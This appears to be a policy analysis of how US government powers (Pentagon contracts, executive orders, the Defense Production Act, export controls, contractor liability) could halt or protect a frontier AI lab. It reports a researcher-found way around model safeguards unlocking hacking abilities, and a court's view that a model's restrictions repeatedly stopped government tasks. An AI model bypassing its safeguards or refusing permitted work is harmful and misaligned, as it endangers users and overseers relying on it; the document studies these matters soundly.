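Officials also worried that the software might fail them in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record link this complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses.

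On February 24 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but added that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either exclude the company as a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential, and Rita Lin, the judge in the case, later counted that against the government.

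### How quickly the Pentagon switched

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, this would have required Nvidia to stop selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. So the Pentagon could threaten nearly all of Anthropic's revenue, although their agreement supplied well under 4 percent of it.

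In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. The designation was much narrower than the social media post. Anthropic told customers that the designation applied only to Claude used directly in Pentagon contracts, and that military contractors could use Claude for everything else.

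Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. These agencies either relied on Claude less than the military did or were willing to accept the disruption.

The Pentagon had replacements available. OpenAI announced a deal to supply it within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Toh and Ayoub report that the department had certified xAI's Grok for classified systems. By mid-June, according to The Executive Brief's *Commerce can shut Anthropic down*, the Pentagon was reporting that at least two-thirds of its AI work no longer ran on Claude. That shift took about 15 weeks. At the same rate, moving all of the work off Claude would take a little over five months, close to the 180 days the Pentagon had allowed.

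This is the best available estimate of switching time, but it is probably optimistic. The Pentagon had a reason to make the change look easy, and a count of workflows does not measure whether the new models did the work as well as the old ones. The hardest systems to move would also tend to be moved last.

Even a six-month wait for a substitute could protect a lab only briefly. Officials might defend a supplier while waiting for its replacement, and their support could be enough to end a halt of a few weeks. But the shuttle was grounded for 32 months, which would be long enough for the Pentagon to replace a lab several times.

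### Where the case stands

Because the Pentagon had used two laws, Anthropic challenged it in two courts, and they reached different results.

In San Francisco, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended the president's ban and Hegseth's measures in that case. Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had punished it for publicly criticizing official policy. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

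The other law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under that law. In the ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The majority did not think Anthropic had bad intentions, but held that the law did not require them. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

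Lin had looked into one of the refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and was less troubled by it. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the courts settle the matter, Anthropic can sell to other agencies, but the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in Pentagon work.

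Winning in court would not restore the Pentagon as Anthropic's customer. Lin's injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor. Courts can stop the government from unlawfully punishing a supplier, but they are unlikely to make it keep buying from that supplier.

### Why several suppliers weaken the protection

The Pentagon kept using frontier AI during the dispute, while Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. This suggests that when several labs sell similar models, contracts protect the government's access to AI more than they protect any one company. In April, the appeals court weighed the interests similarly when it refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court set a "relatively contained risk of financial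 harm to a single private company" against the military's need to secure vital AI technology during an active conflict.

Two earlier military projects fit the same pattern. Google worked on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, but declined to seek further contracts for it after more than 3,000 employees protested. The project continued without Google, and the Pentagon now plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the system that grew out of it. Trope quotes the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit saying there was "no shortage" of willing companies and that 60 had applied for its latest AI project.

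The second project was an augmented reality headset for soldiers. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract for it worth up to $22 billion, more than 100 times the ceiling of Anthropic's agreement. Microsoft did not produce an effective prototype, and despite the contract's size, the Army transferred it to Anduril, a defense technology company, which continued the project.

Anthropic's case is an imperfect test of what would happen after a disaster. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic because it would not accept a contract term, and nobody had accused Claude of killing anyone. A lab that had accepted every term might find officials more forgiving after an accident, but it would also face a much angrier public. The government has shut out a major company after an accident before, when it suspended BP from new federal contracts following the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The Anthropic dispute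 is good evidence that the Pentagon can replace a leading lab within months, but much weaker evidence about the circumstances in which it would choose to do so.

It also shows that the officials expected to argue for a supplier may be unable to do so. Anthropic's supporters in the appeals court included former service secretaries, retired senior officers, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, and employees of OpenAI and Google, all of whom filed briefs. None of the briefs came from the serving officials who had been using Claude. They could hardly oppose their own department in court, and their reliance on the product had little influence once the president had taken a side. After a disaster, they would be freer to speak up if the president wanted the lab to survive, but the lab would then need their help less.

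When the government has several suppliers and drops one, the others also lose bargaining power. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

### When a lab is hard to replace

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from classified systems. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months, three times the six months the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. The Pentagon could switch quickly because it had already begun working with other labs and had certified at least one of their models. If a disaster exposed a fault that several labs' models shared, there might be no cleared substitute, and officials would have good reason to fight to keep the models they already had.

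The government might not need to save the company, though. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the Pentagon's systems, so the military could keep using the model even if Anthropic closed. Eventually the Pentagon would need newer versions, because, as the appeals court observed, it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The original lab could train them under new owners, or another contractor with rights to the model could. In its 2025 guide to buying AI, the Pentagon already aims to secure rights to modify and upgrade systems, in some cases without the original developer. Those rights would help the work continue and make the Pentagon less dependent on the company.

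A lab with a clearly better model is also harder to replace, and Anthropic's experience in the spring of 2026 supports this. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on new contract language. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity work. Around the middle of that month, less than two months after the president wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it", news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. Amodei also met senior White House officials to discuss working together.

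The labs are therefore interchangeable only while their models are about equally good at what the government needs. A lab that is far ahead in something urgent, such as finding security flaws, has protection while the lead lasts, but only for government use of that model. The Commerce Department issued the June 2026 directive against Anthropic even though Anthropic had Mythos.

Dependence could also grow. Toh and Ayoub found that Pentagon contracts for AI have increased sharply since 2020 and go increasingly to a handful of companies. A model that helps run command systems would also be harder to remove than one that drafts reports. But much of the money goes to firms that build the surrounding systems. The Army's 2025 contract with Palantir, a data analytics company, is worth up to $10 billion, 50 times the ceiling of Anthropic's agreement. In some Pentagon systems, Anthropic only supplied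 a model to a larger contractor. That contractor may become very hard to replace, but it can change the model inside its product, as Anthropic's partners began to do in March. One of them, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration.

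## Presidential orders and emergency powers

When President Trump turned against Anthropic in February 2026, the officials who used its models could do little to help. A president who wanted to rescue a lab after a disaster could do much more, because he can direct federal agencies, make companies prioritize government orders and lift export controls. A president can also use these powers to stop a lab, and in 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened to use several of them against Anthropic.

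### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has legal force only where the Constitution or an act of Congress authorizes it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The army needed the steel, but the Supreme Court ruled against Truman because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

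After an AI disaster, a president could tell agencies to keep buying a lab's models and tell the Justice Department to treat any case against the lab as a low priority. The president could also pardon the lab for federal crimes, as Trump did in March 2025 for the company that ran the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

A president could not stop victims' families from suing. Most of their claims would arise under state law, and an executive order cannot make a private company immune to state law. The president also could not provide the kind of funding Congress gave NASA after Challenger, because Congress decides how much the government may spend.

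Even the duties an executive order gives agencies offer a company little protection. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, contains the standard closing clauses. Agencies must carry it out within existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it gives nobody a right that a court could enforce against the government. A lab that relied on a promise in such an order would have no remedy if the president changed his mind.

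The next president can also cancel an order with a signature. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recounts that four months later his Commerce Department announced it would rescind a Biden-era rule on exports of advanced AI because the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Presidential protection may therefore end before an investigation finishes. If a halt began in December 2026 and lasted as long as the shuttle's, it would end in August 2029, seven months after Trump leaves office.

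### The orders on AI since 2025

The administration set out its view of AI as a strategic technology in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which contains more than 90 recommendations for cutting regulation, building data centers and selling American AI abroad. The plan is a policy document, so agencies need separate legal authority to carry out each part. It recommends that agencies prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services, but leaves open what should happen to the company responsible.

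The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closest to a state program. Under it, the Department of Energy is combining its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models into one research platform. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and 20 other organizations signed agreements to take part. If one of them caused a disaster, the department could continue with the others.

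In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The order itself cancels no state law. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. But Congress had passed no general AI law, and Trump asked his advisers to draft one. The order would do little to help a lab after a disaster, because a family can sue for negligence without a state AI law.

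Executive Order 14409 is more relevant to a lab whose models worry the government. It set up a process for showing models to the government before release, mainly to assess their hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests, and its director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

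Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorizes a mandatory license for new models. That limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export powers against a lab without violating the order, and it did so ten days later.

After a disaster, a lab that had taken part in the review could point out that officials had examined the model. Some officials might then defend the lab to protect their own reputations, while others might accuse it of hiding something. The review offers no legal protection, and it focuses on hacking, so a model could go through it and still cause another kind of disaster. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had not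 released the process as of October 13, so the public could not judge how it worked.

In June 2026, Trump also issued a memorandum on AI in national security. Like an executive order, a presidential memorandum instructs the government's own agencies. On September 29, the day six companies signed the White House accord, he ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

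| Action | What it gives the labs | Would it help after a disaster? | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A stated policy of light regulation and more data centers | Slightly, as a political argument for continuing the work | The White House |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Research partnerships with the Department of Energy | It could keep scientific projects going, with or without a particular lab | Any president, or Congress through the budget |
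| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits and funding threats against states that regulate AI | It might discourage new state rules, but families could still sue | Any president; judges can reject the lawsuits |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Early contact with officials and no license requirement under the order | It might give a lab allies among the officials who saw its model | Any president |
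| Memorandum on national security, June 2026 | Instructions to security agencies about AI | Only for work those agencies still wanted | Any president |
| "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | A grander official name | No | Any president |

Only Genesis and the pre-release process involve the government dealing directly with individual labs, and neither obliges it to keep a lab in business.

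### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, as the Korean War began, and presidents have since used it for much more than weapons. Trump and Biden both invoked it during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Trump has used it in his second term to increase mineral and energy production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

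The best-known power in the Defense Production Act is the priority order, which lets the president require a company to fill government orders needed for national defense ahead of its other business. The Act also allows loans and other incentives to increase production of critical goods, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*.

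If a lab's model caused a disaster and the lab's board, on its lawyers' advice, wanted to shut everything down, the Pentagon could order the lab to keep running the models the Pentagon used for cyber defense. The lab would have to assign staff and computers to that work before serving anyone else. This would be strong protection for the work, and it is the closest American law comes to letting a president order a private lab to keep operating.

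It would do much less for the company. The lab would earn money from the government's order, but government business is a tiny share of its revenue, and the order would not require the public to buy chatbot subscriptions. Loans could help more, but covering Anthropic's expenses of about $190 million a day would take a great deal of money from Congress.

It is also unclear how far a priority order could reach into an AI lab. No court had to rule on Hegseth's February threat to use the Act against Anthropic because, according to the legal site Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea within days. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side.

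An order for access to a model the lab already sells is probably the easiest to defend. Commerce Department rules let a company turn down a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its usual terms of sale. A lab could use both grounds to resist an order to train a new model or remove its usage restrictions. After a disaster, though, a frightened lab might welcome an order.

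A company would welcome an order under the Defense Production Act partly because of section 707, titled *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (2019) in the US Code. Under that section, a company owes no damages or penalties for any act or failure to act that resulted "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

The simplest use of section 707 is as a defense against customers who sue over late deliveries. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late during the Vietnam War, when the company was also filling military orders. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned a verdict of about $24.5 million for the airline. A lab could raise a similar defense if it cut off business customers to free its computers for the Pentagon.

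Injury claims are harder to decide. If the Pentagon ordered a lab to keep a model running and the model then killed people, the lab would argue that the deaths resulted indirectly from obeying the order. The families could reply that the order required the lab to supply the model but did not require inadequate testing. The lab's argument would be stronger if officials had dictated the settings that caused the harm.

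The Agent Orange litigation shows another gap. Chemical companies made the herbicide, which American forces sprayed in Vietnam, under orders backed by the Act, and in 1984 they settled with veterans for $180 million. Two of them tried to recover their costs from the government, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996. It reasoned that section 707 gives a company a defense in court but does not require the government to reimburse one that settles or loses.

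Timing is a bigger problem for a lab. Section 707 covers harm that results from obeying an order, so a priority order issued after a disaster could reduce the lab's risk in later work but could not protect it from claims over the disaster itself. Those claims might still bankrupt the lab while it was working under federal orders, and the government would then need to keep the staff and computers together under someone else.

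The power to issue new orders was also close to expiring in early December 2026. Congress has extended the Act's expiration date many times. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved it from September 30 to December 11. That extension was part of a stopgap funding package that became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A separate House bill would extend the Act by five years.

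Section 707 does not expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) points out. Writing about a lapse in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone said that if the rest of the Act lapsed, agencies could not place new priority contracts but could arguably still issue orders under existing ones. Congress renewed the Act after that lapse and will probably do so again, but it might ask more questions if the first beneficiary were a lab that had just killed people.

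### The June 2026 directive, day by day

In June 2026 the government used its powers against a lab rather than to protect one. The action involved Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a related model, Mythos 5.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which relies on press reports, says the episode began when another American company contacted senior officials. The company told them that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to hacking abilities Anthropic had tried to block.

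The Commerce Department responded with a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department notify a single company, privately and without warning, that it now needs a license to export something. The department had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. This one required a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

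Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreign users on such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available. The government letter about foreigners therefore also cut off American customers, mainly because of how Anthropic's service worked. A lab that could reliably check its users' nationality might be able to keep serving domestic customers under the same kind of order.

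Anthropic obeyed the order but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the letter had given no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It considered the finding minor and believed other companies' public models could do the same things. It warned that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

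Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders compare the two accounts. In the weeks before releasing Fable, Anthropic had tested the model's safeguards with the US government, among others, and the government still restricted it. This supports Anthropic's complaint about the process, though not necessarily its view of the risk.

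On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Three days later Lutnick wrote in a second letter that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). He let "certain trusted partners", American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained switched off. The same day OpenAI, which had shown its next models to the government, released them first to a small group of approved partners, as officials had asked.

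On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He said the department had reconsidered the risk of the models reaching hostile users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them before they caused trouble, and cooperate with the government, DW reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

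The government restored access first for the uses it valued most. Organizations protecting critical infrastructure regained access to a model after two weeks, while the general public and Anthropic's ordinary commercial business came last. After a disaster, officials could restore access only to trusted partners and keep it that way for months or years. The government would then have most of what it wanted from the model, but the company would have lost most of its market.

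### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Export controls traditionally apply when somebody sends an item across a border or gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law calls a "deemed export". Using Fable 5 did not obviously involve either, because the model ran on Anthropic's servers and customers only sent requests and received answers. Tech Policy Press wrote that "access to capability" crosses the border while the model itself stays in the country.

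The department had long seemed to agree. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress had also proposed a bill to give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that the department explained in 2016 that merely being able to access technology does not count. Fable's users never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but Anthropic's engineers do, so the department had a better argument for restricting the engineers. The department had also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, then applied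 it to all foreigners worldwide.

The department's best reply is that access could amount to a slow export of a model if a Chinese lab can copy much of the model's ability by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs do this. The essay counters that engineers can also work backward from finished software to something like its source code, yet the rules exclude finished software from deemed exports.

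Rozenshtein suggested another route, in which each answer from the model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. The June letter did not use that theory because it targeted the models themselves. The president could also have tried his emergency economic powers, which let him restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. But Congress has excluded "informational materials" from those powers, and that route is even weaker according to the Harvard essay.

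These objections would matter little during a crisis. Anthropic thought the directive was wrong and still complied within hours. The customer sued 11 days after the letter, and the government withdrew the controls a week after that, leaving no order for a judge to strike down. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court. A company could eventually win the legal argument and still have its best products switched off for months after a disaster.

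The doubts might matter more in a halt that lasted for years. A lab would have time to sue, and losing every foreign customer would give it a strong reason to. Soon after the directive, Just Security suggested that the department might have only private letters of this kind to use unless the government considered broader safety rules. A disaster could push Congress to pass a clearer law, which would probably give the government firmer power to stop a model.

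### The pause in cryptography research

By the fall the government was slowing the labs without issuing any public order. In early December 2026, several news organizations reported that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the conversations had started in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their models were progressing much faster than expected on problems that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects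 the internet, and said there was no immediate threat.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reported that all three companies had paused such work at the NSA's request. Anthropic's had been on hold since October, and Google's had stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for people in the industry who did sensitive cryptography work, and it wanted to see important findings first.

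The companies' reaction was fairly mild. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Some researchers at the labs were frustrated. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research, adding that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

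In this pause, the administration set aside its own race argument because it worried more about what would happen if the results leaked to China than about falling behind. One of the sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If both figures are right, Anthropic gave up about two thirds of its lead in this field. The administration had refused to slow AI down in September, but was willing to accept that loss a few weeks later.

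The pause covered only one line of research, and the labs continued to train and sell models. But VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". After the June directive, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) had already questioned how voluntary the pre-release process was. A lab that has seen what an export letter can do will probably treat a request from the NSA as close to an order.

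### Whether strategic status protects a lab or exposes it

Treating AI as a national security matter has given officials more reasons to intervene. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 because it feared that foreign spies or hackers could use the model's abilities, and the NSA asked for a pause because the research was powerful. Officials are likely to have such fears more often as models improve.

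Strategic status also puts the labs in contact with agencies that have the tools to intervene. The NSA can test models in secret and ask for changes. The Commerce Department can cut off a model on short notice by sending a letter. After a disaster, officials would already have the contacts, the legal theories and some practice. Most of the presidential actions described above can slow a lab down far more quickly than they can help it pay its bills or settle its lawsuits.

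The June directive is also good evidence for the other side. The halt covered only two models, and the government reversed it completely after 18 days, even though Anthropic was suing the administration over the Pentagon's ban. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company, given the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. If the government will do that for a company it is fighting in court, it might do at least as much for one it likes.

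The reversal was also easy, since Lutnick needed only to sign another letter. He did not have to satisfy outside groups, as NASA did after Challenger. A president who wanted a lab's products back after a disaster could act as quickly, at least on restrictions that his own officials had imposed.

We can learn much less from the 18-day halt about whether a lab could survive a long one. From April to June, Anthropic was taking in about $127 million a day. Even if the directive had stopped all of its sales, 18 days would have cost about $2.3 billion, less than 2 percent of the $131 billion it had on hand. Losing the same revenue for 32 months would cost about $124 billion, nearly all of that money, if the company did not cut its costs.

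The circumstances would also be different. In June the government had a report of a weakness and no known victims, and Anthropic could respond by working on its safeguards and promising to cooperate. After a disaster, it might take months to learn which fault had caused it. Lutnick could withdraw a letter without having to answer to victims, but a commerce secretary who withdrew one after hundreds of deaths would face hearings in Congress and lawsuits from the families.

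The president's view of the lab would also matter more than it did for NASA, because Congress had given NASA a budget and a mission that did not depend on one official's opinion of its administrator. A private lab protected only by orders and letters would need to stay on good terms with the White House throughout the investigation, and then with the next president.

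## Legal liability after a disaster

A president could put a lab's products back into service after a disaster, but the victims' families could still sue the lab. American courts give some private companies part of the government's legal protection. Whether a frontier lab would get it depends mostly on who bought the model and how detailed the buyer's specifications were.

### Why it is easier to sue a company

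Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives the US government's consent to many negligence suits, but a judge hears them without a jury and cannot award punitive damages, and the Act's exceptions bar some claims.

Two of those exceptions would matter if a government agency had trained the model that caused a disaster. The discretionary function exception covers decisions that involve policy judgment, such as how much risk to accept to launch earlier. The combatant activities exception covers claims arising from combat in wartime. The agency's lawyers would argue that its choices about testing, safeguards and release dates all involved policy judgment. They might lose if an employee had broken a mandatory rule, for instance by skipping a test that the agency's regulations required.

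These exceptions protect the government and its employees, but Congress left contractors out of the Act. Without a federal law to the contrary, states can regulate a federal contractor on the same terms as any other company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

People injured by a company's product can sue under ordinary state law, claiming that the company was careless, designed the product defectively or failed to warn its users. A jury usually decides, and in most states it can add punitive damages. The victims' lawyers can also demand internal emails and test results before trial, which is a particular problem for a lab whose own researchers have warned about its models.

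Families would still have to prove that a fault in the model caused the deaths. The lab could blame the customer who installed the model or the criminal who misused it, and courts have not settled whether an AI model is legally a product. People who lost only money usually cannot sue for negligence unless they had some relationship with the company, so a lab could owe less than the total losses after a purely economic disaster.

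### The government contractor defense

The government contractor defense took its modern form in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned when his helicopter crashed during a training exercise, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract had required that design. The Supreme Court reasoned that nobody could sue the government for choosing it, since the choice was a matter of discretion, and that a state jury would interfere with the government's decision if it held the manufacturer liable for the same choice.

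Under Boyle, the manufacturer of military equipment escapes a claim about a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to those specifications
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not

The first condition excludes much of what the government buys. A supplier generally gets no protection if it sells the military a stock model or if the specifications did not address the alleged defect. In the Court's example, a contract sets an air conditioner's cooling capacity but leaves its construction to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can meet that contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires, so someone hurt because the feature was missing can sue.

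### Hencely v. Fluor

For years, some federal appeals courts gave contractors in war zones much broader protection than this, but the Supreme Court ended that on April 22, 2026.

The case began at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where the engineering company Fluor worked for the US Army. The military required its contractors to hire Afghans where possible, and it approved Ahmad Nayeb even though it knew he had once been involved with the Taliban. On Veterans Day 2016, Nayeb detonated a suicide vest on the base, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had stopped to question him, suffered a fractured skull and permanent brain injuries.

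The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. Its supervisors had let Nayeb check out tools he did not need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb. On the day of the attack, nobody escorted him off the base after his shift, though the rules required it, and he went undetected for nearly an hour. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under the law of South Carolina, where two of its subsidiaries are located. The lower courts dismissed the case, holding that federal law blocked state claims against contractors working under military command in wartime, even when the contractor had disobeyed the military's instructions.

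The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Boyle protects a contractor only when the government directed "the very thing" that the suit challenges. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans and run logistics on the base. Hencely claimed that Fluor had supervised Nayeb badly, which the Army had neither ordered nor authorized. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without finding Fluor liable.

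Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, thought the Constitution barred the suit because it gives only the federal government the power to wage war. Alito expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the military for approving Nayeb. Lawyers might then question commanders and demand sensitive documents, and a jury might have to judge the Army's wartime decisions.

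That objection would be stronger in a case about a classified AI system, where almost every relevant document might be secret. The government can sometimes end such a case by invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. Officials could use the privilege to help a lab they wanted to save, but only in disputes over secret work.

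The Trump administration had sided with Fluor and asked the justices to block any suit that arose from both combat and work within the scope of the contract, but they declined. A lab could therefore have the president's support in court and still have to stand trial. Congress could change the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has already protected contractors in one dangerous field, atomic weapons testing.

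### The same model in a weapon and in a power grid

Suppose the Army commissions a drone that uses a frontier lab's model to recognize targets. The contract allows the drone to fire without human approval once the model's confidence reaches 90 percent. During a test in the United States, the model mistakes a bus on a nearby road for a target, and 40 people die.

The families sue the lab and argue that the 90 percent confidence threshold was too low. The Army chose that threshold and wrote it into the contract, so the lab meets the first condition. The drone's records show that the model's confidence was 93 percent when the drone fired, so the drone did what the contract required and the lab meets the second. The lab meets the third because, before the test, it gave the Army its figures on how often the model was confident and wrong. The judge dismisses the claim.

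The families could also argue that the lab trained the model on too few pictures of civilian vehicles. If the contract set only an accuracy score and left the training to the lab, the case resembles the air conditioner example, and the defense fails at the first step. Even with precise specifications, the lab would lose the defense at the second step if it had installed an update that made the model less accurate than the contract required. It would lose at the third step if it had hidden a bad test result.

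Now suppose an electric utility buys the same model as an ordinary commercial service and uses it to balance supply and demand on its grid. During a heat wave, the model shuts off power lines it should have kept running, and hundreds of people die as homes lose air conditioning and hospitals lose power. The federal government approved no specifications because it wasn't the buyer.

| Question | Drone, claim about the Army's 90 percent rule | Drone, claim about the lab's training | Model sold to a utility |
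|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government approve precise specifications for the disputed feature? | Yes, in the contract | No, only an accuracy score | No, it was not the buyer |
| Did the product conform to them? | Yes | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Did the lab warn of dangers it knew about? | Yes | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Result | The judge dismisses the claim | The claim goes ahead | The claim goes ahead |

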